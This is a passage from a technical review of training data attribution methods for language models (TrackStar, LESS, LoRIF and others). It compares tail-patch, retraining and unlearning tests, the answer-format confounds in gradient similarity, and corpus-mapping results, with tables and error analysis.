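For the 8-billion-parameter model, MRR is slightly higher on facts the model gets wrong (0.379) than on facts it gets right (0.358), so the trend could not simply come from larger models knowing more of the answers. But the trend is based on three models, with one training run each, and MRR measures TrackStar's rankings, not influence directly. If gradients from better models are easier to tell apart after compression, MRR would rise even if the models had learned their facts from the same kinds of text.

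The two smaller models' scores had begun to level off at 65,536 projected dimensions. The 8-billion-parameter model's scores were still rising, so the method would probably do better on it with less compression, but doubling the number of dimensions would double the index to 174 terabytes. Chang and colleagues suggest that tracing facts takes unusually many dimensions because there are so many names to distinguish, and that other tasks may need fewer.

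Li and colleagues ran into the same limit with LoRIF, their method for storing each layer's projected gradient as two vectors. For a fixed amount of storage, keeping more dimensions with a rougher approximation worked better than keeping fewer dimensions accurately. On a 70-billion-parameter model, LoRIF's tail-patch scores were up to 2.2 times LoGRA's, and it used less storage.

### Adding a document and removing one

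*Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* describes the tail patch as a measure of "direct, causal impact". The tail patch is a real intervention, but it takes a training step on a document after the model is finished. A claim about where the model learned a fact is about what would have happened if that document had been left out of training.

Either effect can be larger than the other. Suppose a page first appeared in training when the model gave "USA" a probability $p$ of 0.01, and the finished model gives it 0.95. The loss gradient for this token is proportional to $1-p$, so, other things being equal, a step on the page now moves the margin only about a twentieth as far as it did then. Conversely, if a thousand pages state a fact that the model is still unsure of, another step on any one of them may help, although deleting that page would have changed almost nothing.

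*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the examples that have influenced a model most are not necessarily the ones to train it on next. A tail patch tests which examples to train on next.

Researchers have retrained models without the documents only for smaller training sets. On FTRACE, Yu and colleagues removed 11,522 training examples, the same number that the benchmark labels as proponents of the 50 test facts. They then retrained the models and compared their accuracy with that of models retrained on all the data. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, with one standard error.

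| Examples removed | Share of labelled proponents removed | Loss on the 50 facts | Loss on other facts with the same relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labelled proponents | 100% | 9 ± 3 | 1.1 |
| BM25's selection | 76% | 15 ± 5 | 2.4 |
| TRAK's selection, as published | 13% | 8 ± 2 | 4.2 |
| TRAK's, with uncorrected margin gradients | 24% | 40 ± 4 | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC's, with uncorrected margin gradients | 27% | 44 ± 2 | 15.3 |

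This is the best evidence that influential documents and statements of a fact are different sets, because here the documents are removed from training entirely. Removing every labelled proponent lowers the score by 9 points, while removing an equally large set that contains about a quarter of them lowers it by more than 40. The published version of TRAK, run on a single model, shows no such advantage, so using gradients isn't enough to produce it.

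The last column supports the idea that the model learns a pattern from many of the influential documents. Removing the best gradient selections also lowers accuracy on other facts of the same kind, such as other people's birthplaces, but changes accuracy on unrelated facts by at most 4 points. Removing the labelled sentences has little effect on either. The model in this test has 300 million parameters and learned the facts during fine-tuning, so a pretraining run could give different proportions.

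*DATE-LM* includes a similar test on FTRACE with larger models, using LESS as the gradient method. Llama-3.1-8B still answered 39% of the queries correctly after retraining without the ten examples BM25 ranked highest, and 29% after retraining without the ten LESS ranked highest. Yet LESS had an MRR of only 0.010 on this task, compared with 0.850 for BM25. The ordering was the same for two smaller models. *DATE-LM* reports no margins of error for these results, and some of the gaps are small, such as 36% against 30% for Llama-3.2-1B.

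Two groups have checked the tail patch against retraining. Berdoz and colleagues removed the top-ranked samples, retrained their model in full and measured how much worse it predicted the generated text. They conclude that the tail patch is a meaningful substitute that requires much less compute. Li and colleagues compared tail-patch scores with a measure of how well each method predicts the outputs of models retrained on subsets of the data. The two measures agreed closely for every method except one, which ranks documents by the similarity of the model's internal representations.

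That exception weakens the comparison between TrackStar and text search. The tail patch seems reliable for choosing between gradient methods, which are all designed to predict a training step. BM25 and Gecko aren't designed to do that, and neither is the method for which the agreement broke down. A tail-patch lead of 2.5 to 1 over BM25 may therefore overstate the difference that deletion would show, although the retraining tests suggest there is one. Unlearning, which is meant to undo a document's effect on a trained model, approximates deletion with less compute.

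### Margins of error and repetitions

Chang and colleagues' result tables give no margins of error, but the standard error of MRR has an upper limit. A reciprocal rank lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 0.5, and the standard error of the average over 5,415 independent queries is at most 0.007. The gains from normalization (0.202) and from the mixture (0.070) are far larger than this. The scores of 0.290, 0.295 and 0.300 differ by only 0.005 to 0.010, so the T-REx table isn't enough to determine whether $V$, $R$ or both is best for finding statements of a fact. Comparing the methods query by query might be.

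The tail-patch scores have no equally useful limit. A change in probability can be positive or negative, and a few large changes could dominate an average of 0.9 points. Without the spread of these changes, we can't tell whether the 0.02-point difference from adding $V$ to $R$, or the 0.03-point difference from the mixture, is more than chance. The results also depend on a single training run for each model size.

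To test the effect of prompt wording, Chang and colleagues repeated the main T-REx comparison with two other sets of templates. TrackStar's tail-patch scores were +1.16% and +0.79%, compared with +0.57% and +0.22% for BM25, and the methods ranked in the same order each time. TrackStar's MRR fell from 0.365 to 0.331 and 0.299, so a change of wording can matter about as much as the mixture does.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the C4 search. Chang and colleagues released their prompts, the model's outputs and a tool for browsing the retrieved passages. Repeating the search would also require the trained model, its optimizer state and the gradients of 365 million passages.

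The closest independent test was much less favorable. Yu and colleagues ran a simplified TrackStar on their invented facts. With the usual loss gradients, it found 14% of the right documents for the made-up functions and 7% for the sorting rules, while BM25 found nearly all of them. Chang and colleagues could attribute a low MRR partly to other influential texts in a huge corpus, but that explanation is weaker here because the model could not have learned a made-up answer from documents about other functions.

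When Yu and colleagues added distractor lines, which copy the query's wording and end in the same answer, the share fell to 3%. Some of these lines may truly influence the prediction, as a directory of colleges would, so not all are errors. Yu and colleagues also suspect that normalization favors the distractors because they are only about 12 tokens long, but did not test this.

Their version left out the division by $\sqrt V$, because the optimizer state was unavailable, and computed $R$ from the training documents alone. In TrackStar, the missing mixture is meant to suppress texts that merely resemble the prompt, so the distractor result is weak evidence about the full method. The omission less obviously explains the 14% without distractors, where the documents were written to avoid the wording of the queries. Switching to margin gradients and averaging each document's ten highest token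 scores raised that figure to 96%, which suggests that the loss gradients of confidently predicted tokens were the main cause of the low score.

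## Tests beyond fact tracing

Fact tracing looks for the documents behind one short answer. Many people who use gradient scores have broader goals, such as finding training examples that teach a skill or mapping which parts of a corpus a model's abilities depend on. For these goals, a high score could reflect the skill itself or something that often accompanies it, such as the layout of the answers.

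### Separating the task from the answer format

Multiple-choice exams mostly test factual knowledge, so a method that matches exam questions with one another could be responding to the knowledge or to the one-letter answers. Kim and colleagues separated the two by rewriting the questions of five benchmarks, which cover trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and predicting the output of programs. They put each benchmark into seven answer formats, which fall into three classes:

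- a judgment (True/False or Yes/No)
- a choice among four options (labeled A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4)
- an answer written in JSON, a notation for structured data

This gave 35 datasets. For 64 examples from each, they computed the gradient of the loss on the answer alone. They left out the embedding and output layers so that shared vocabulary could not drive the similarity. They then compared every pair of datasets using the noise-corrected cosine.

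| Pair of datasets | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|
| Different benchmarks, same format class | about 0.4 |
| Same benchmark, different format classes | about 0 |
| Different benchmarks, different format classes | −0.001 on average |

By this measure, science questions with options A–D resemble mathematics problems with options 1–4 more than they resemble the same science questions in True/False form. This pattern held in eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and from early pretraining checkpoints through the later stages of fine-tuning.

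The result mostly reflects what the examples in a dataset have in common, not how individual questions relate to their rewritten versions. Each figure averages over 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of examples, of which at most 64 compare a question with its own rewritten version. Even if those 64 pairs had much higher cosines than the rest, the average would barely change. Fact tracing depends on this kind of similarity between two texts about the same thing, so the experiment doesn't show that gradients carry no information about content.

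The task may still matter within a format class. The common directions of two multiple-choice datasets have a cosine of 0.4, which is an angle of 66 degrees, so they differ considerably, and some of that difference may come from the task. For these benchmarks, the experiment rules out only a sizable task direction that stays the same when the answer format changes.

This experiment used only some of the gradient corrections needed for language models. Kim and colleagues averaged the loss over the answer tokens and normalized each gradient to unit length, but did not apply Adam's scaling or a curvature matrix. TrackStar's mixed matrix, which weakens directions that the queries share, might reduce the effect of a shared answer format, but nobody has yet tried it on these 35 datasets.

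### What LESS selected

Xia and colleagues wrote that LESS goes beyond surface form and finds data that exemplifies the reasoning skills a task needs. To test this claim, Kim and colleagues examined the selections that Xia and colleagues released, which contain 13,533 examples for each target benchmark and random seed. LESS made these selections using both Adam's update and normalization to unit length, so they show whether the format effect persists when both are used.

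Simple rules sorted the examples by answer format and matched hand labels on 27 of 30 examples. Kim and colleagues then divided each format's share of the selection by its share of the whole pool. The last column below is this ratio times the pool share.

| Target | Format of its answers | Share of pool | Ratio | Share of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Option letter | 0.9% | 3.7 | 3% |
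| BBH | Step-by-step reasoning | 3.2% | 2.4 | 8% |
| TydiQA | Short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 | 48% |

For every target, the target's own answer format makes up a larger share of the selection than of the pool, although the pool contains no data from the three benchmarks. But letter answers still make up only about 3% of the MMLU selection. The share of long answers changes more, falling from 68% of the pool to about 14% of the selection, so most of the selected examples must have short or yes/no answers. This general shift toward brief answers fits the short texts that Xia and colleagues' own length figures showed for MMLU.

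The figure for BBH depends on how its format is defined. One source consists of worked reasoning, but the rules classified only 6% of its examples as step-by-step answers. If all of its examples are counted as step-by-step answers, the ratio falls to 1.7, but the format's share of the selection rises to almost two-thirds. Writing out the steps may also be part of the skill that BBH tests, so it is debatable whether this is a match of form at all.

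These selections are therefore weaker evidence than the 35 datasets, in which the format and the task vary independently. Text embeddings or keyword search might also select examples in the target's format, and Kim and colleagues don't compare their selections with ones made by those methods. They cite earlier work in which a search for harmless examples with gradients similar to those of harmful examples returned lists, bullet points and math questions.

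LESS can still select useful data. Kim and colleagues concede that data in the right format often raises benchmark scores, and they dispute only the claim about reasoning skills. Examples that give a model practice in answering briefly may be worth selecting to improve its MMLU score, but the same ranking would mislead someone who wants to know where the model learned its biology.

### Separating the scores from the selection rule

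A data-selection method needs a way to measure similarity and a rule for choosing a training set from the similarities. Published comparisons often change both at once. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, varied them separately. They compared LESS's gradients with two ways of turning texts into vectors that take less compute, a weighted average of the model's internal states and an off-the-shelf text encoder. They used cosine similarity for all three.

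In their first experiment, they ranked a pool of instruction data by its similarity to example questions from a target task and divided it into ten bands. They then trained Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each band. If the similarities are meaningful, training on a nearer band should give a lower loss on the example questions. With LESS's gradients, it did on all five target tasks. With the other two kinds of gradient, nearness predicted the loss poorly, and in some cases the farthest band gave the lowest loss.

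Accuracy followed the loss less closely. LESS's bands predicted test performance well on four of the five tasks. Yet when Nayak and colleagues trained only on the nearest band, the text encoder's selection did better than LESS's on four of the five, despite a much higher loss. Gradient scores estimate changes in loss, so it makes sense that they predict loss best. A model could also lower its loss by learning the expected form of an answer without getting better at finding the right one. That would fit the format results, but this experiment doesn't test it.

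A second experiment varied the number of selected examples from 500 to 10,000. Selecting examples with LESS's gradients gave the lowest loss on every task and the best test performance on three, while selecting with the model's internal states gave the best test performance on school mathematics. Random selection often did as well as the other methods when more examples were selected. With a different pool, Dolci Instruct, the two methods that use less compute than LESS matched or beat it on test performance. In some settings, fine-tuning did not improve the model, whichever method selected the examples.

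LESS ranks candidates by their highest similarity to any query, so the selected examples can all come from one query's candidates. Dai and colleagues found this problem when they used LESS for several benchmarks at once. As a hypothetical example, suppose one query's best candidates have cosines of 0.30, 0.28, 0.26 and 0.24, and another's have 0.15, 0.14, 0.13 and 0.12. With room for four examples, LESS selects all four from the first query's candidates. A round-robin rule, which takes the best remaining candidate for each query in turn, selects two for each.

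When all the selection rules used LESS's gradients, LESS's own rule gave the highest loss on three of the five tasks. Round-robin tended to give the best test performance for small selections, while rules that spread the selection over the whole set of queries did better for larger ones. A poor result for LESS can therefore come from its selection rule rather than its gradients. The study doesn't show how much Adam's scaling or normalization to unit length contributes, because it tests LESS's gradients only with both in place.

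### How far the corrected gradients agree

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared the gradients directly, without a downstream task. They fine-tuned seven models on five datasets each and used 12 methods to score 1,000 documents for each pairing of model and dataset. Four of the methods use gradients: raw, unit-length, Adam-adjusted and Hessian-adjusted. The others use the model's internal states, text embeddings or shared words. The Adam adjustment applies to both the query and the document, whereas LESS adjusts only the document.

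They measured agreement in three ways:

1. Whether two methods find the same documents similar to one another.
2. Whether they rank all the documents in the same order for a given query.
3. Whether one method's scores predict which of two random documents the other ranks higher.

The gradient methods agreed well on the first and third measures but much less on the second. The full rankings from the Hessian-adjusted gradients had negligible correlation with those from the other gradient methods. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of individual documents without agreeing on a ranking of the whole set.

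That conclusion needs care, because a full ranking consists of such pairwise comparisons. If two methods put a share $c$ of all pairs in the same order, Kendall's rank correlation, one of the measures in the study, is

$$\tau=2c-1 .$$

The pairwise test, however, fits a separate weight for each query, and this weight can be negative. A method that reverses another's ranking therefore predicts that ranking perfectly. Apart from sampling noise, the test's accuracy is about $(1+|\tau|)/2$. If the correlation $\tau$ is $+0.6$ for one query and $-0.6$ for another, the average is 0, but the accuracy is 80% for both. High accuracy with a negligible average correlation suggests that the order is reversed for some queries. A reversal would rank the most harmful documents as the most helpful.

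A high accuracy can mean little when raw gradients are compared with unit-length gradients. Dividing by a norm never changes the sign of a score, so both methods rank every document with a positive score above every document with a negative one. If half the scores are positive, the two methods must order half of all random pairs the same way. Guessing the order of the remaining pairs would bring the agreement to 75%, which is roughly the level that separates pairings within the gradient family from other pairings in the study.

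Scores with and without a correction could agree over random pairs and still put entirely different examples at the top of the ranking, which is all a search returns. In Chang and colleagues' search of C4, for example, the results were almost useless when gradients were not scaled to unit length. Agreement over random pairs is therefore a poor guide to whether a correction matters for retrieval. It is more informative for tasks that use the whole ranking, such as discarding the lower half of a dataset.

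Agreement between families of methods was low. Scores from text embeddings or shared words predicted the gradient methods' choices with at most 65% accuracy on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Schoenegger and Roth therefore advise against trying to save compute by using a method from another family to shortlist candidates for a gradient search. The shortlist could leave out the documents that the gradients would rank first.

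For one reading-comprehension question, all five nearest neighbors by raw gradient had numbers or dates as answers. For a request the model should refuse, the neighbors had almost the same refusal wording. For some mathematics queries, the neighbors' solutions were broken into steps in the same way. These cases are hand-picked and use raw gradients, but they fit the finding that gradients closely follow the form of an answer.

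### Mapping a corpus and unlearning parts of it

In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), from Georgia Tech, EleutherAI and other institutions, used TrackStar to study whole regions of a corpus. They examined OLMo3-7B, whose training data, Dolma3, is public. After removing duplicates, they sorted web pages and documents from Dolma3 by 24 topics and 24 formats, giving 576 bins. They scored up to 10,000 documents from each bin, 5.7 million in all, or about 0.45% of the distinct documents. The whole project took about 37,000 GPU-hours.

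The queries came from four multiple-choice benchmarks. SocialIQA asks about everyday social situations, ARC-Challenge about science, and two parts of MMLU about social sciences and technical subjects. For each benchmark, the researchers averaged the query gradients into one and then averaged the scores of the documents in each bin. They found scores for single documents too noisy to interpret.

Their version of TrackStar, run with Bergson, scales gradients to unit length and uses the matrix mixed from documents and queries. The published steps don't include division by $\sqrt V$. The document gradients come from the base model and the query gradients from its instruction-tuned version, which follows the benchmarks' prompts more reliably. The scores therefore compare gradients from models with different parameters.

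SocialIQA's scores across the 576 bins correlated at only 0.06 to 0.22 with those of the other three benchmarks, which correlated at 0.76 to 0.86 with one another. Technical documentation scored highest for those three. For SocialIQA, the highest bin was customer support about literature, which consists largely of short questions and answers from book clubs and scored 16 standard deviations above the average bin.

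One bin that extreme accounts for 44% of the variance in SocialIQA's map ($16^2/576$). Without it, the reported scores imply correlations with the other benchmarks of about 0.35 to 0.37, still far below 0.76. So the bin exaggerates the contrast but doesn't account for all of it.

The bin is also tiny, with about 34,000 of the 1.1 billion documents that the researchers sorted, but equal sampling gives it the same share of the sample as bins with millions. Its score measures the influence of an average document in the bin, not the bin's total contribution to training. Matlin and colleagues chose this design so that they could measure small regions at all.

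To check the scores, they used machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget chosen documents. For each of the 24 topics, they took the 200 documents with the highest influence on a benchmark and trained the model to predict them badly while keeping its performance on other text. With $g_{\text{keep}}$ and $g_{\text{forget}}$ as the loss gradients on the two sets, each step is

$$\theta'=\theta-\eta\left(\frac{g_{\text{keep}}}{\|g_{\text{keep}}\|}-\frac{g_{\text{forget}}}{\|g_{\text{forget}}\|}\right).$$

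Unlearning normally stops once the model predicts the forgotten documents no better than it originally predicted shuffled versions of them. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with random documents from the same topic. Three seeds per topic gave 72 comparisons for each benchmark. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more accuracy the model lost from forgetting the influential documents than from forgetting the random ones.

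| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Median extra loss | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 80.3% | 1.60 | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| MMLU, technical subjects | 59.7% | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 75.2% | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.4% | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

Only SocialIQA gives clear evidence that the scoring method finds documents that matter for a benchmark, and the method showed little or no success on three others. The 72 comparisons are not independent, since three share each topic, but the SocialIQA result remains significant when the test uses one average per topic ($p=0.022$). For ARC-Challenge, forgetting the influential documents did slightly less damage than forgetting random ones.

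The size of the control sets is unclear. The paper's first version describes them as equal in size to the influential sets, while HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the project's data page, lists 1,000 random documents and 200 influential ones. If the data page is right, the SocialIQA result is more impressive in one respect, since 200 influential documents did more damage than 1,000 random ones. But the two conditions would then differ in the number of documents as well as in how the researchers chose them.

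The controls also match the influential documents in topic but not in format. Documents with high SocialIQA scores may often be questions and answers or other conversational text, whatever their topic. Unlearning them could then hurt the model's handling of that kind of text rather than its social reasoning. The format experiments make this a serious alternative explanation. Drawing the controls from the same bin as each influential document would test it, but Matlin and colleagues leave single-bin unlearning to future work.

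The evidence that the damage is specific to the target is also mixed. The first version of the paper reports the ratio of the accuracy lost on the target benchmark to the average change on the other three. For the topic with the highest SocialIQA score, this ratio was 8.6 with influential documents and 11.6 with random ones. By this measure, the damage was more specific to the target with random documents, although the ratio is unstable when the changes on the other benchmarks are close to zero.

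In the revised abstract of August 2026, the group reports that selective damage also occurred in two other models, Comma and DCLM, which were trained on different corpora, but that the maps did not transfer. A region that supports social reasoning in one corpus may therefore not do so in another.

### What unlearning adds to the tail patch

A tail-patch step trains the model further on a document, so it can miss content that the model already knows. Unlearning moves the model in the opposite direction and can reveal that it depends on this content. Each unlearning step divides the forget gradient by its norm, so the step does not shrink just because the model predicts the document well and therefore has a small gradient.

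The tail patch is also closer to the score itself than unlearning is. It stays close to what the dot product predicts, whereas unlearning goes well beyond that linear estimate, taking many steps until the model predicts the documents much worse. Unlearning is also measured by accuracy on a whole benchmark, so a slightly higher probability for one wording is not enough. Unlearning random documents shows how much damage the procedure does by itself.

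Unlearning a set of documents differs from training the model without them. Suppose a thousand pages give similar advice about comforting a friend. Training the model to predict 200 of them badly may suppress what it learned from all thousand. Retraining without the 200 might change nothing, because the model would learn the same thing from the other 800. Damage from unlearning therefore shows that the model relies on something these documents contain, but not that the model learned it from them.

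Such redundancy is a problem for the scores as well as the tests. Yu and colleagues kept the training procedure fixed, changed one property of the corpus at a time, and found that redundancy and distractors each lowered attribution performance. Matlin and colleagues accordingly limit their claim on their project page, saying that unlearning supports the importance of regions in aggregate but does not identify individual documents as causes.
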